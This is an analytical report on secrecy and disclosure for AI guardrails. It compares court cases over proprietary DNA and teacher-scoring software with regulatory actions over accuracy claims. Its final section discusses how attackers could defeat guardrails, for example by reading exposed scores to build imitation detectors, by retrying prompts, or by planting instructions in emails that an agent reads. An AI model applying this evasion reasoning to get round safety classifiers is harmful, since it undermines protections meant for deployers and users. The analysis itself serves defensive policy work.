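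This is weaker evidence of harm to innocent people than it sounds. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results towards false links, but it also removed some false links. For the ratios that the lab would have reported, their appendix shows 23 false links with the function and 23 without it. Adams was a co-author and two other co-authors worked for public defenders, so they had no motive to play the problem down. The evidence that the lab should have reported the change is much stronger, because the change affected nearly a quarter of the samples used to approve the program. A dated list of changes would have alerted defence lawyers without revealing any code.

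### A school district that couldn't check its own scores

The Houston case is the closest to a guardrail purchase, because the customer couldn't examine how the product worked either. From 2011 Houston's school district rated many teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared test-score growth among a teacher's students with the state average. SAS divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to get an index. The district treated teachers with an index of −2 or below as ineffective, and in 2012 it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers.

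The district knew the threshold but could not check the score, because SAS withheld its algorithms and software from the district as well as from the teachers. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that the district had never verified or audited the scores or hired anyone else to do so. The district admitted that mistakes could occur and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

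The judge let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial. Due process requires a public employer to give a protected employee enough detail to show that a reason for dismissal is wrong. The teachers' other constitutional claims failed, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. Dismissing someone based on a secret score can therefore be unlawful even if using the score as a measure is lawful.

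The judge didn't make SAS hand over its code. He wrote that when secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy", in a passage quoted in *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017). SAS could keep its code secret, but the district might have to stop using the product to dismiss people. The district later settled. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the national teachers' union AFT, it agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them, and it paid $237,000 in legal costs.

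This remedy pressures a vendor commercially without forcing it to disclose anything. To keep selling for high-stakes uses, the vendor has to offer some way to check its scores. It may choose to lose the customer instead, and the union said that Houston had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a right to an explanation

European courts have started from the rights of the person being scored. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused an applicant a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The applicant asked how the check had worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided the dispute, case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025.

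The court held that EU data protection law gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough on its own, so the customer's right is not a right to the algorithm. The company might meet this requirement by showing how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, if it had told the customer that an extra year at the same address would have been enough, the customer could have checked the address record or disputed the rule.

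In the EU, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret. The American judges in Chubbs and Pickett also weighed competing interests, but there the defendant first had to show a need for the code.

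### Do developers need this much secrecy?

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognise a special privilege for trade secrets. Trade secret law mainly stops rivals from taking a company's work, and a defence expert who inspects code under a protective order isn't taking it. A privilege can block even that inspection, so it protects the owner more than trade secret law does. Courts can reject irrelevant requests under their ordinary rules and use protective orders for the rest, as they do when companies sue each other.

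Perlin replies that source code is exceptionally easy to copy. By 2015 Cybergenetics had spent 20 years and millions of dollars on TrueAllele, and he said competitors wanted to replicate it. He also argued that developers of free, open-source programs usually don't validate them before release, because perfecting software is expensive. These are good reasons not to publish the code, but they do little to justify withholding it from an expert with no ties to a rival. A Pennsylvania court missed this distinction in 2012 when it accepted that Cybergenetics couldn't market TrueAllele if the program were available for free.

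Protective orders carry some risk for developers. FST's code was initially covered by one and was later published on a public website. But the public agency that created FST had already stopped using it and didn't oppose publication. A company still selling its product would have much stronger grounds to object. Protective orders can also fail the public. The order in the FST case kept Adams's findings for 15 months from other defendants whose cases had relied on the same program. An audit of a guardrail under similar terms might help one bank without informing any of the product's other customers.

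In *Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018), law professor Natalie Ram rejects the claim that innovation depends on this secrecy. She argues that governments both fund and buy most criminal justice technology, so they can reward developers in other ways, such as research grants, prizes and better purchasing terms. *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* (Siems, Strandburg and Vincent, 2022) adds that copying can't easily remove the advantage held by the first successful DNA programs. Crime labs want software that judges will accept, and judges tend to follow earlier rulings, so a copycat would still have to win acceptance in court.

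The arguments by Ram and by Siems and colleagues are weaker for guardrails, because governments don't dominate that market and a new guardrail doesn't need a judge's approval. A rival that obtained a vendor's weights or training data could start competing with it almost at once. Both arguments therefore give little support for making guardrail vendors reveal their internals. That doesn't justify hiding error rates, though, because a rival can't copy them into a product.

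Developers also say that validation studies make code review unnecessary. These studies run the program on samples with known contributors, and if the answers are right, the code presumably works. Pickett's judges objected that only seven of 36 TrueAllele studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and that Perlin was an author of six of those and advised on the seventh. According to Upturn, a group that campaigns for fairness in technology, the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was also newer than every study the company cited. These objections are mostly about who ran the tests and on which version, so independent tests of the current version would answer them without access to the code.

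The judges also had reason to want the code itself because no true likelihood ratio exists outside the model, so nobody can check whether 1.62 quintillion is right. Drawing on Ram's article, they said that a tester who can see the code will search for bugs more effectively.

Past errors support both sides. In FST, code review exposed a change that the lab's studies had not revealed. The judges also cited a coding fault in STRmix that affected 60 cases and required 24 new likelihood ratios, but they acknowledged that testing had detected STRmix's errors before anyone examined the code. The program's developer complained in STRmix (2021) that some of the briefs in the Pickett case contained incorrect information about the program.

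A 2019 Idaho law limits secrecy for pretrial risk assessments, which help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It requires the records used to build and validate such a tool to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing, and lets defendants review the calculations and data behind their own scores. Siems and colleagues quote the bill's rule that neither builders nor users may "assert trade secret or other protections" to block discovery in a criminal case. A vendor that objects can choose not to sell in Idaho. Under the law, defendants don't have to explain what they expect to find in records they haven't seen, as Chubbs had to.

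### How well the comparison with guardrails holds

The people in these cases had rights that a guardrail's customer lacks. Chubbs and Pickett faced prison, and many Houston teachers had a constitutional property interest in their jobs. Due process restrains governments, so a bank that buys a guardrail can't invoke it against the vendor. The bank can instead demand error rates before it signs, run a trial, or choose another product. If the guardrail performs badly, a court will probably treat any lawsuit as an ordinary contract dispute.

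An organisation that can bargain doesn't always do so. Houston's school district was a large buyer, yet it pushed teachers out using scores it had never checked. Wrong scores mostly hurt the teachers, not the district. Siems and colleagues describe crime labs as imperfect agents for the public, because labs gain directly from solving crimes and only indirectly from avoiding wrongful convictions. A company that buys a guardrail has somewhat better incentives, since it loses business when the product blocks good customers. But it may not notice if those customers mostly belong to a small group, such as people who mention that they are gay.

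Users therefore resemble the defendants and teachers more than the deployer does. They didn't choose the guardrail, can't see its score and may have no way to appeal. They usually have much less to lose, since they risk an unanswered question rather than a prison sentence. The comparison is much closer when a guardrail controls an agent that can act on someone's behalf. If a public agency's guardrail wrongly stopped a benefit payment, the claimant could make an argument much like the Houston teachers'. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling could help people in the EU, but only with automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, which few blocked chat messages would have.

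Guardrails are also easier to check than DNA software. Someone can read a flagged message and judge whether it was harmful, just as an inspector can check whether a weapon detector's alarm was right. The judges in Pickett similarly contrasted DNA software with breathalysers, whose readings a laboratory can compare with a blood sample. Reviewers still found errors in a breathalyser's code, so outside tests don't catch everything. But because such tests are possible, it is harder to justify demanding a guardrail's weights, and much easier to justify demanding error rates, dated version histories and permission to test.

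Guardrail vendors have one reason for secrecy that DNA software companies lack, because an attacker who learns a guardrail's rules can rewrite a prompt to get around them. Reading TrueAllele's code doesn't let a suspect change the DNA he left on a gun. The risk of evasion is a serious objection to publishing the rules, but a much weaker one to showing them to an auditor under a protective order.

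## What came out when vendors of other detection tools had to support their accuracy claims?

Researchers or regulators have challenged the performance claims for a hospital alert, a weapon scanner, an AI-text detector and a program that writes medical summaries. The alert and the text detector did much worse in outside tests than their vendors had claimed. In three of the four cases, regulators used advertising law, which lets them demand a company's evidence even where no statute requires the company to disclose error rates.

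### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a proprietary model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC of 76–83%, where random guessing would give 50%.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these, giving it a sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) of 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of those alerts were correct. It caught only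 183 sepsis cases in which doctors had not promptly given the patient antibiotics.

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold that suits a team willing to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would then have missed more. Raising the threshold also couldn't have closed the gap in AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Tuning could have changed little else, because the first version of the model used fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

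Epic had probably measured something different from what outside researchers measured. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one cause of the discrepancy was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion. The paper also points to Epic's use of a nonclinical definition of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. Epic's figures were therefore achievable somewhere, but a hospital had no way to know whether it would get them.

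Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, trained on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. It outperformed the old version in all four. To compare the systems, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

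| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% | AUC | Share of alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Michigan** | 14 | 82% | 13% | 30% |
| **Oregon Health & Science University** | 29 | 85% | 26% | 15% |
| **Emory** | 37 | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| **MetroHealth** | 35 | 92% | 20% | 20% |

The same threshold would therefore produce very different results in different hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss far more than 40% of its cases.

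Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. The results may also slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count toward the definition of sepsis.

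Even the share of correct alerts depends on how they are counted. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. At Michigan, 13% of alerts were correct when each patient was counted once. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, and an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, staff would have to deal with 69 alerts for each correct one.

These results support Epic's own figures for the new version, AUCs of 83–86%, reasonably well. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic as the source of Epic's figures. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model. Publishing the bad results probably helped improve the product, but it didn't get every customer to switch.

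### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners to schools and other venues. The company advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops, and cut staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Evolv's scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a scanner at a New York school missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. Gizmodo's *Feds say Evolv is over-hyping AI tech in gun detectors* reports that school officials raised the sensitivity setting and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%.

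The 50% is almost certainly a share of the students who walked through. If it were a share of all alarms, the other half would have been for real weapons, which is hard to believe of any school. On the first reading, a school with 1,000 students would have gone from about 250 needless searches each morning to about 500. Evolv added a more sensitive setting for knives in 2023, but said it would still miss some knives, would raise more false alarms and might require extra staff.

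Extra staff can cost more than the scanners. Granite School District in Utah leased its scanners for four years for $280,000 in total, and the guards who operated them cost another $250,000 a year, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Over four years, staff would make up nearly 80% of the bill, so a wrong claim about staffing could mislead a buyer more than a wrong claim about the scanners' price.

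Granite defended its purchase, calling the scanners an "effective deterrent" and saying that fewer students had brought weapons since the district installed them. The scanners may well have deterred students, since even a scanner that misses many knives can deter students who don't know that it does. But the district offered only a correlation, and a metal detector or a guard might have had the same effect.

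Evolv's settlement required it to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and barred it from making false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons or avoid false alarms. It didn't require Evolv to publish error rates for each sensitivity setting, which the New York school needed before it chose a setting.

### Workado's AI-text detector

Workado sold consumers a tool to detect AI-written text and promoted it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

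Workado said it had developed its tool with blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. The FTC's complaint alleged that the training data consisted only of academic abstracts and ChatGPT text, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI content detection company settles FTC allegations of misrepresentations* (2025). The claimed 98% accuracy may therefore have been roughly right for academic writing. Jigsaw's figures for its hate-speech detector had a similar weakness, since they held for comments like those in its own data but not for other text. A guardrail vendor could make the same mistake if it tested its product on public jailbreak collections and then sold it to a bank.

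Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI crackdown continues* reports that the FTC approved a final order against Workado on 28 August 2025. Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its detectors unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as claimed. It must also keep that evidence and file compliance reports with the FTC.

### Pieces Technologies and the undefined rate

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records. The software isn't a detector like the other products, but the company made the kind of claim that guardrail vendors make. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that the AI made up or got wrong. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative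 AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software.

The two limits are the same number. A hospital would have to ask whether "critical" and "severe" also mean the same thing, whether the rate is per summary or per sentence, and who checks for errors.

The last question matters because such a low rate is very hard to measure. As with false alarms on harmless messages, the rarer the error, the larger the sample a tester needs. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough material, but checking 300,000 of them at one a minute would take a person 5,000 hours. Any practical test would have to use software for much of the checking, and the result would depend on how many errors that software missed.

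Texas alleged that the rates Pieces advertised were probably inaccurate and might have broken the state's consumer protection law. In September 2024 it announced a settlement, an assurance of voluntary compliance. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such metrics, it must clearly disclose what they mean and how it calculates them. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claims.

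Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its rate. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one if Pieces asks. Texas published no measured rate of its own, so outsiders still can't tell who was right. The settlement does at least address the right problem, because a hospital that knows how the rate is defined can check it on its own summaries.

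### How advertising law reaches failure data

The FTC's power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1984 FTC policy, a company that makes an objective claim about a product implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. It must have that basis before it advertises. If the advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, such as laboratory tests, the company must have at least that much.

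When the FTC investigates an accuracy claim, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, for the test results, customer complaints and internal emails related to it. The company can't refuse just because these are trade secrets, though the FTC has to keep trade secrets confidential. If the evidence is missing or contradicts the claim, the FTC can file a complaint, which is public and may contain the damaging figures. The FTC only has to prove that the company lacked a reasonable basis for the claim, not that the product is bad.

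The FTC could make the same demand of a guardrail vendor. Check Point has claimed a detection rate above 98% and a false positive rate below 0.5% for its guardrail. If the FTC asked, Check Point would have to produce tests that support both figures, presumably at the same threshold. Selling mostly to organisations wouldn't necessarily protect a vendor, since many of Evolv's customers were school districts.

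It is less clear how good the evidence must be. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model. Evolv and Workado both settled, so no court ruled on whether their evidence was good enough.

Advertising law is a slow way to learn about failures. The FTC filed its complaint two years after the stabbing in New York, when some schools had already been paying for scanners for over two and a half years. Regulators also see public advertisements more easily than figures in private sales presentations, although the law covers both, and they can investigate only a few of the many companies that make such claims.

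The larger gap is that vendors that make no measurable claims have nothing to substantiate. Microsoft, which says no universal estimate of its filters' accuracy exists, faces little risk under this rule, and a start-up that promises "enterprise-grade protection" faces only slightly more. A vendor that publishes detailed error rates takes on the most legal risk, even if its product is the best. A careful lawyer might therefore advise a vendor to replace its figures with vague claims, which would leave buyers worse off.

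The privacy group EPIC (2025), which is unrelated to Epic Systems, urged the FTC to treat conduct like Workado's as unfair as well as deceptive. An unfairness case doesn't depend on a false claim, so the FTC could in principle bring one against a vendor that makes no accuracy claims. But it would have to show a substantial injury that customers couldn't reasonably avoid, and a guardrail vendor would answer that a bank could have run a trial before signing.

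### The US rule that made health software show its performance

HTI-1, a federal rule on health software, filled this gap by requiring performance information even from companies that advertised nothing. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, finalised it in late 2023. The rule applies to software with ONC certification. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software.

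Since January 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool with their certified software, such as a sepsis alert, have had to show users 31 facts about it. These "source attributes" work like a label. They include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, its known risks and the data it learned from. The regulation, which ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces, asks for several facts about validity, or how accurately the tool predicts what it is meant to predict:

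- its measured performance on test data from the same source as its training data
- its measured performance on data from elsewhere, and who ran that test
- how the tool performs on the hospital's own data, and how often someone checks
- how often the developer updates it and corrects problems with its performance

HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy and didn't specify an accuracy measure. Developers could also mark results from outside data and from the hospital's own data as unavailable. A label could therefore meet the rule with only the developer's own test result, the kind of figure that misled hospitals about Epic's first model. But an external validation field marked unavailable is still useful to a buyer, because it shows that the developer had no such result to offer.

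The label went to users of the software, not to the public. That may be why Wong and colleagues cited a video call as their source for Epic's figures in February 2025, a month after the requirement began.

ONC has now removed it through a new rule, HTI-5, which eliminates both the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The health department published the rule on 28 October 2026, and the removal takes effect on 28 December. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria but ultimately dropped 14 and revised seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Although it scaled back those cuts, it still removed the source attributes.

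ONC's reasons deserve some weight. Clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) replies that the label's main readers were always the hospital teams that choose tools and monitor their safety, not doctors on shift. Most commenters opposed the change, some for this reason. The reply seems right to the extent that a purchasing team needs the label only a few times a year, so how often clinicians open it is a poor measure of its value. Guardrails would raise the same issue, because an engineer who handles alerts has little use for an error rate that the purchasing team badly needs.

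From 28 December, a hospital that wants these facts will have to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends doing so at purchase and at every update, and recording how often staff override each tool. A large hospital system can probably insist on getting the facts, but a small rural hospital may not have anyone who knows what to ask for. Under HTI-1, it would have received the same label as every other hospital.

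## Does keeping scores and thresholds secret make a guardrail harder to defeat?

Hiding live scores from the people whose messages a guardrail screens probably makes the guardrail harder to defeat, at least for a while. Security gains almost nothing from hiding overall error rates from buyers, because nobody can use a percentage to get a message through. Cases in between, such as a list of attacks that the vendor hasn't fixed yet, are more difficult.

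### The vendors' argument

Someone whose message gets blocked can change it and try again, usually with almost no effort. If the guardrail returns only "blocked", the attacker has to guess which changes helped, whereas a score shows how close each attempt came to passing. Attackers who can see scores therefore need fewer attempts, which gives the deployer's security team less time to notice them.

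Finer scores can reveal more. A response with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A score from AWS, which uses six values, carries up to 2.6 bits, and a score with three decimal places carries up to about 10. Real responses carry less because most of them cluster around a few values.

Exposed scores have been officially recorded as a security flaw at least once. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, published in March 2020 in the US standards agency's database of software vulnerabilities, describes an email filter from the security company Proofpoint that included its scores in the hidden headers of emails. An attacker could collect the scores, build an imitation of the detector from them, and use it to write malicious emails that scored well. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's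 severity as 3.7 out of 10, or "low". Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) points out that the scores came from a single spam engine, which customers commonly use together with another scoring service. An email that scored well on the imitation could therefore still be caught by the other service.

Keeping thresholds secret adds much less protection than keeping scores secret. An attacker who knows that the threshold is 0.93 can't do much without seeing what a message scored, and one who sees both scores and decisions will soon work out the threshold.

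### Why a threshold is a poor key

The usual reply to arguments for secrecy is Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a guardrail is insecure if it fails once outsiders understand how it works.

The principle allows a system to depend only on certain secrets. *Security by Obscurity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than an algorithm. People can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. And if a key is random, its owner can calculate how much work it would take to guess it.

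A guardrail's threshold is easier to guess than a cipher's key and harder to change without side effects. Check Point offers four settings, and an attacker who doesn't know which one a deployer chose can assume the strictest. Changing the threshold also changes the guardrail's error rates, whereas a cipher works equally well with a new key. The detector itself is better hidden than the threshold, but it is hard to replace, and many customers may share it.

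Guardrails make mistakes even when nobody knows how they work. Some harmful messages resemble harmless ones so closely that no usable threshold separates them. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the safeguards of leading AI systems had improved, but it could still bypass every system it tested in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

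This weakness partly supports the vendors' case for secrecy. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, observed that in some periods the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent. If nobody can repair a flaw in a defence, publishing it helps attackers without improving the defence. Guardrails are in a similar position today, so vendors can reasonably use some secrecy as an extra layer. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, makes the same case for hiding a program's code, which increases an attacker's work. But a deployer that depends on this extra layer needs to know how weak the product would be without it.

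### Swire's model applied to guardrails

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, examined how far Kerckhoffs's assumption extends beyond ciphers. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", while the military says "loose lips sink ships". In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire explains when each is right by assessing separately how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The table puts guardrail information into his four categories.

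| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | **Public domain:** the names of the settings | **Open source:** error rates, dates of updates |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | **Military:** live scores shown to strangers | **Information sharing:** a weakness that deployers could guard against |

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on how often they can attack, how much they learn each time and whether they share what they learn. Swire's example is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but later ones will walk around it.

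Attacks on a public chatbot take little effort and happen constantly. Swire cited more than 10,000 attacks a month on US military computers as an example of the conditions in which hidden traps stop working. The deployer in the earlier example, with 500 hostile requests a day, would face about 15,000 a month. Secrecy is more useful for an internal agent that reads a company's email, because an outsider who plants instructions in a message may get no reply and only one chance.

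An attacker learns more from a defence when its effects are visible. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which records intruders without their knowledge. A guardrail that blocks a message is like the pit, because the user sees the result. A monitoring product that silently alerts the security team is like the camera, so the case for keeping its thresholds secret is stronger. The advantage of secrecy shrinks once the deployer acts on the alerts, for example by closing accounts.

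In practice it is hard to judge how much attackers learn, as the security expert Adam Shostack warned in *Swire on Disclosure*, a reply to Swire. Swire agreed that the estimate is often difficult. A defender who underestimates what attackers have learned will trust a secret for too long, so a vendor's claim that attackers would need months to work out its rules deserves some doubt.

Attackers can share successful prompts instantly, but many who copy them won't understand them. The security experts Swire interviewed in 2001 said knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, because unskilled attackers followed a script and gave up when a step failed. That delay is presumably shorter now that unskilled attackers can ask an AI model for help.

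Public disclosure helps defenders most when they are numerous and nobody can reach them privately. The maker of a hosted guardrail knows who its customers are and can update the product for all of them at once, so it has less need to announce a flaw publicly than the maker of a program installed on millions of computers. The economic model in *Network Security* describes ordinary software, where disclosing a flaw along with an update protects only the customers who install the update. The same limit applies to deployers that download an open-weight detector.

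A software patch often removes a flaw completely, but a detector retrained on one missed attack may still miss a reworded version. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warns against assuming that disclosure favours defenders in AI research just because it often does in software. One factor it considers is whether an adequate defence exists. Deployers can sometimes add a defence themselves, as with Model Armor's Base64 gap, even if the vendor never changes the product.

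Swire also suggests changing the defences often, or giving each customer a slightly different version, so that attackers can't reuse what they have learned. A vendor could do this with its detectors, but test results would then go out of date faster and might not apply to other customers.

In a 2006 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separates the security motive for secrecy (attackers would use the information) from the competitive motive (rivals would). A vendor that cites "security" as its reason for withholding a miss rate should be able to explain what an attacker could do with the number. If it can't, the motive is probably competitive, and trade secret law already has its own test for that.

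### When people can game a detector

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, examined a similar claim about software that makes decisions about people, such as credit-scoring software. Companies and governments often argue that if people knew how the software worked, they would "game the system", meaning they would get a better decision without changing what the decision-maker cares about.

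Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can game decision-making software only under certain conditions. The software must rely on loose proxies, which are signs only weakly connected to what it is meant to assess. People must also know enough about how the software combines those signs, and be able to change them without too much expense or disruption. For example, a drug smuggler who learns that tickets bought with cash at the last minute attract attention could book two weeks ahead by card, but this might disrupt the smuggling. A mortgage applicant can't easily invent an income that the bank will verify. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that most blanket warnings about gaming are exaggerated.

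Guardrails meet the first two conditions unusually well, because the words in a message are only a loose proxy for its purpose and are easy to change. The third condition gives vendors some protection, since modern detectors combine many signs in complicated ways. But unlike a job applicant, who gets only a few attempts, someone attacking a chatbot may get thousands and can succeed without understanding the detector. Cofone and Strandburg's reassuring conclusion therefore applies only partly to live scores. It applies much better to general facts, such as what kinds of harm a detector covers or where its training data came from, because these don't show anyone which words to change.

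Some attempts to get around a guardrail are harmless. Suppose a guardrail blocks a nurse's question about fatal drug doses. If the chatbot explains which category caused the block, she can reword the question and get the answer she needs. Her rewording corrects the guardrail's mistake, and Cofone and Strandburg count this kind of correction as a benefit of disclosure. The deployer has to weigh it against the help that the same explanation gives to attackers.

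Vendors can also respond to gaming by using stronger proxies. A guardrail for a payment agent might look for suspicious wording in emails, but a thief can change the wording. If the guardrail instead requires human approval for any payment to a new account, a thief may know the rule and still need the money sent to a new account. Publishing a limit, such as requiring approval only above $1,000, would invite thefts of $999, but the rule would still cap each loss. Cofone and Strandburg warn that a company with weak proxies has a "convenient excuse" for secrecy, because the threat of gaming is real and the secrecy also hides the weakness.

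Their 2026 follow-up, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, suggests a way to detect such excuses. It proposes that if a system's errors fall very unevenly on different groups, or mostly in one direction, the law should presume that its owner must disclose more, unless the owner can justify the secrecy. The hate-speech services that rated sentences about gay people more harshly might trigger this presumption. But someone must first measure the errors by group, so the proposal depends on outsiders having access to error rates.

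### What each disclosure would give an attacker

The risk depends on what is disclosed and to whom. The last column of the table shows how easily a vendor or deployer could recover from a leak, based on CITP's point about replaceable secrets.

| Information | Risk if a deployer or auditor has it | Risk if anonymous users have it | Recovery after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall error rates** | Very low | Very low | None needed |
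| **Error rates by language and type of attack** | Low | Moderate, because they show where to try first | Improve the weak areas |
| **Threshold in force** | Low | Low without scores | Change it, and accept different error rates |
| **Live scores** | Low if users can't see them | High | Stop showing them, though imitations may survive |
| **Unfixed failures** | Moderate | High | Fix them quickly |
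| **Detector weights** | High if anyone can copy them | Very high | Train a new detector |

A published miss rate might attract attackers to the weakest product, but an attacker who can retry hardly needs it. If each attempt has an independent chance m of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If a guardrail misses 10% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 90% chance of getting at least one through in 22 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who repeats a poor idea will keep failing, but keeping the miss rate secret wouldn't change the attacker's chances. It would only keep the deployer from knowing that it should limit retries.

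Showing live scores to a deployer is safer than showing them to its users. The scores go to the deployer's application, not to users, so a vendor can easily give deployers scores for tuning and require them to hide the scores from users.

This separation fails if the attacker is also a customer, and a criminal can open an account as easily as a researcher can. Any score that a vendor gives to every new account is therefore available to attackers, who can practise privately and then target a bank that uses the same product. This also weakens the protection for the internal email agent, because its attacker no longer has only one chance. A vendor could verify customers' identities, limit the number of requests or give new accounts coarser scores. These measures would make attacks harder, but they would not stop a well-funded attacker. They would also inconvenience honest researchers unless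 the vendor offered them a separate way to get access.

Trusted testers have already used live scores to improve safeguards. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI tested the biosecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extensive non-public access, and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that led to fixes. The firm credits real-time classifier signals, along with early access and sustained cooperation, for more sophisticated discoveries and faster repairs. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that the work was voluntary. Nobody measured how much the scores alone contributed, but they seem to help skilled people find weaknesses, which is a good reason to show them to an auditor and to hide them from strangers.

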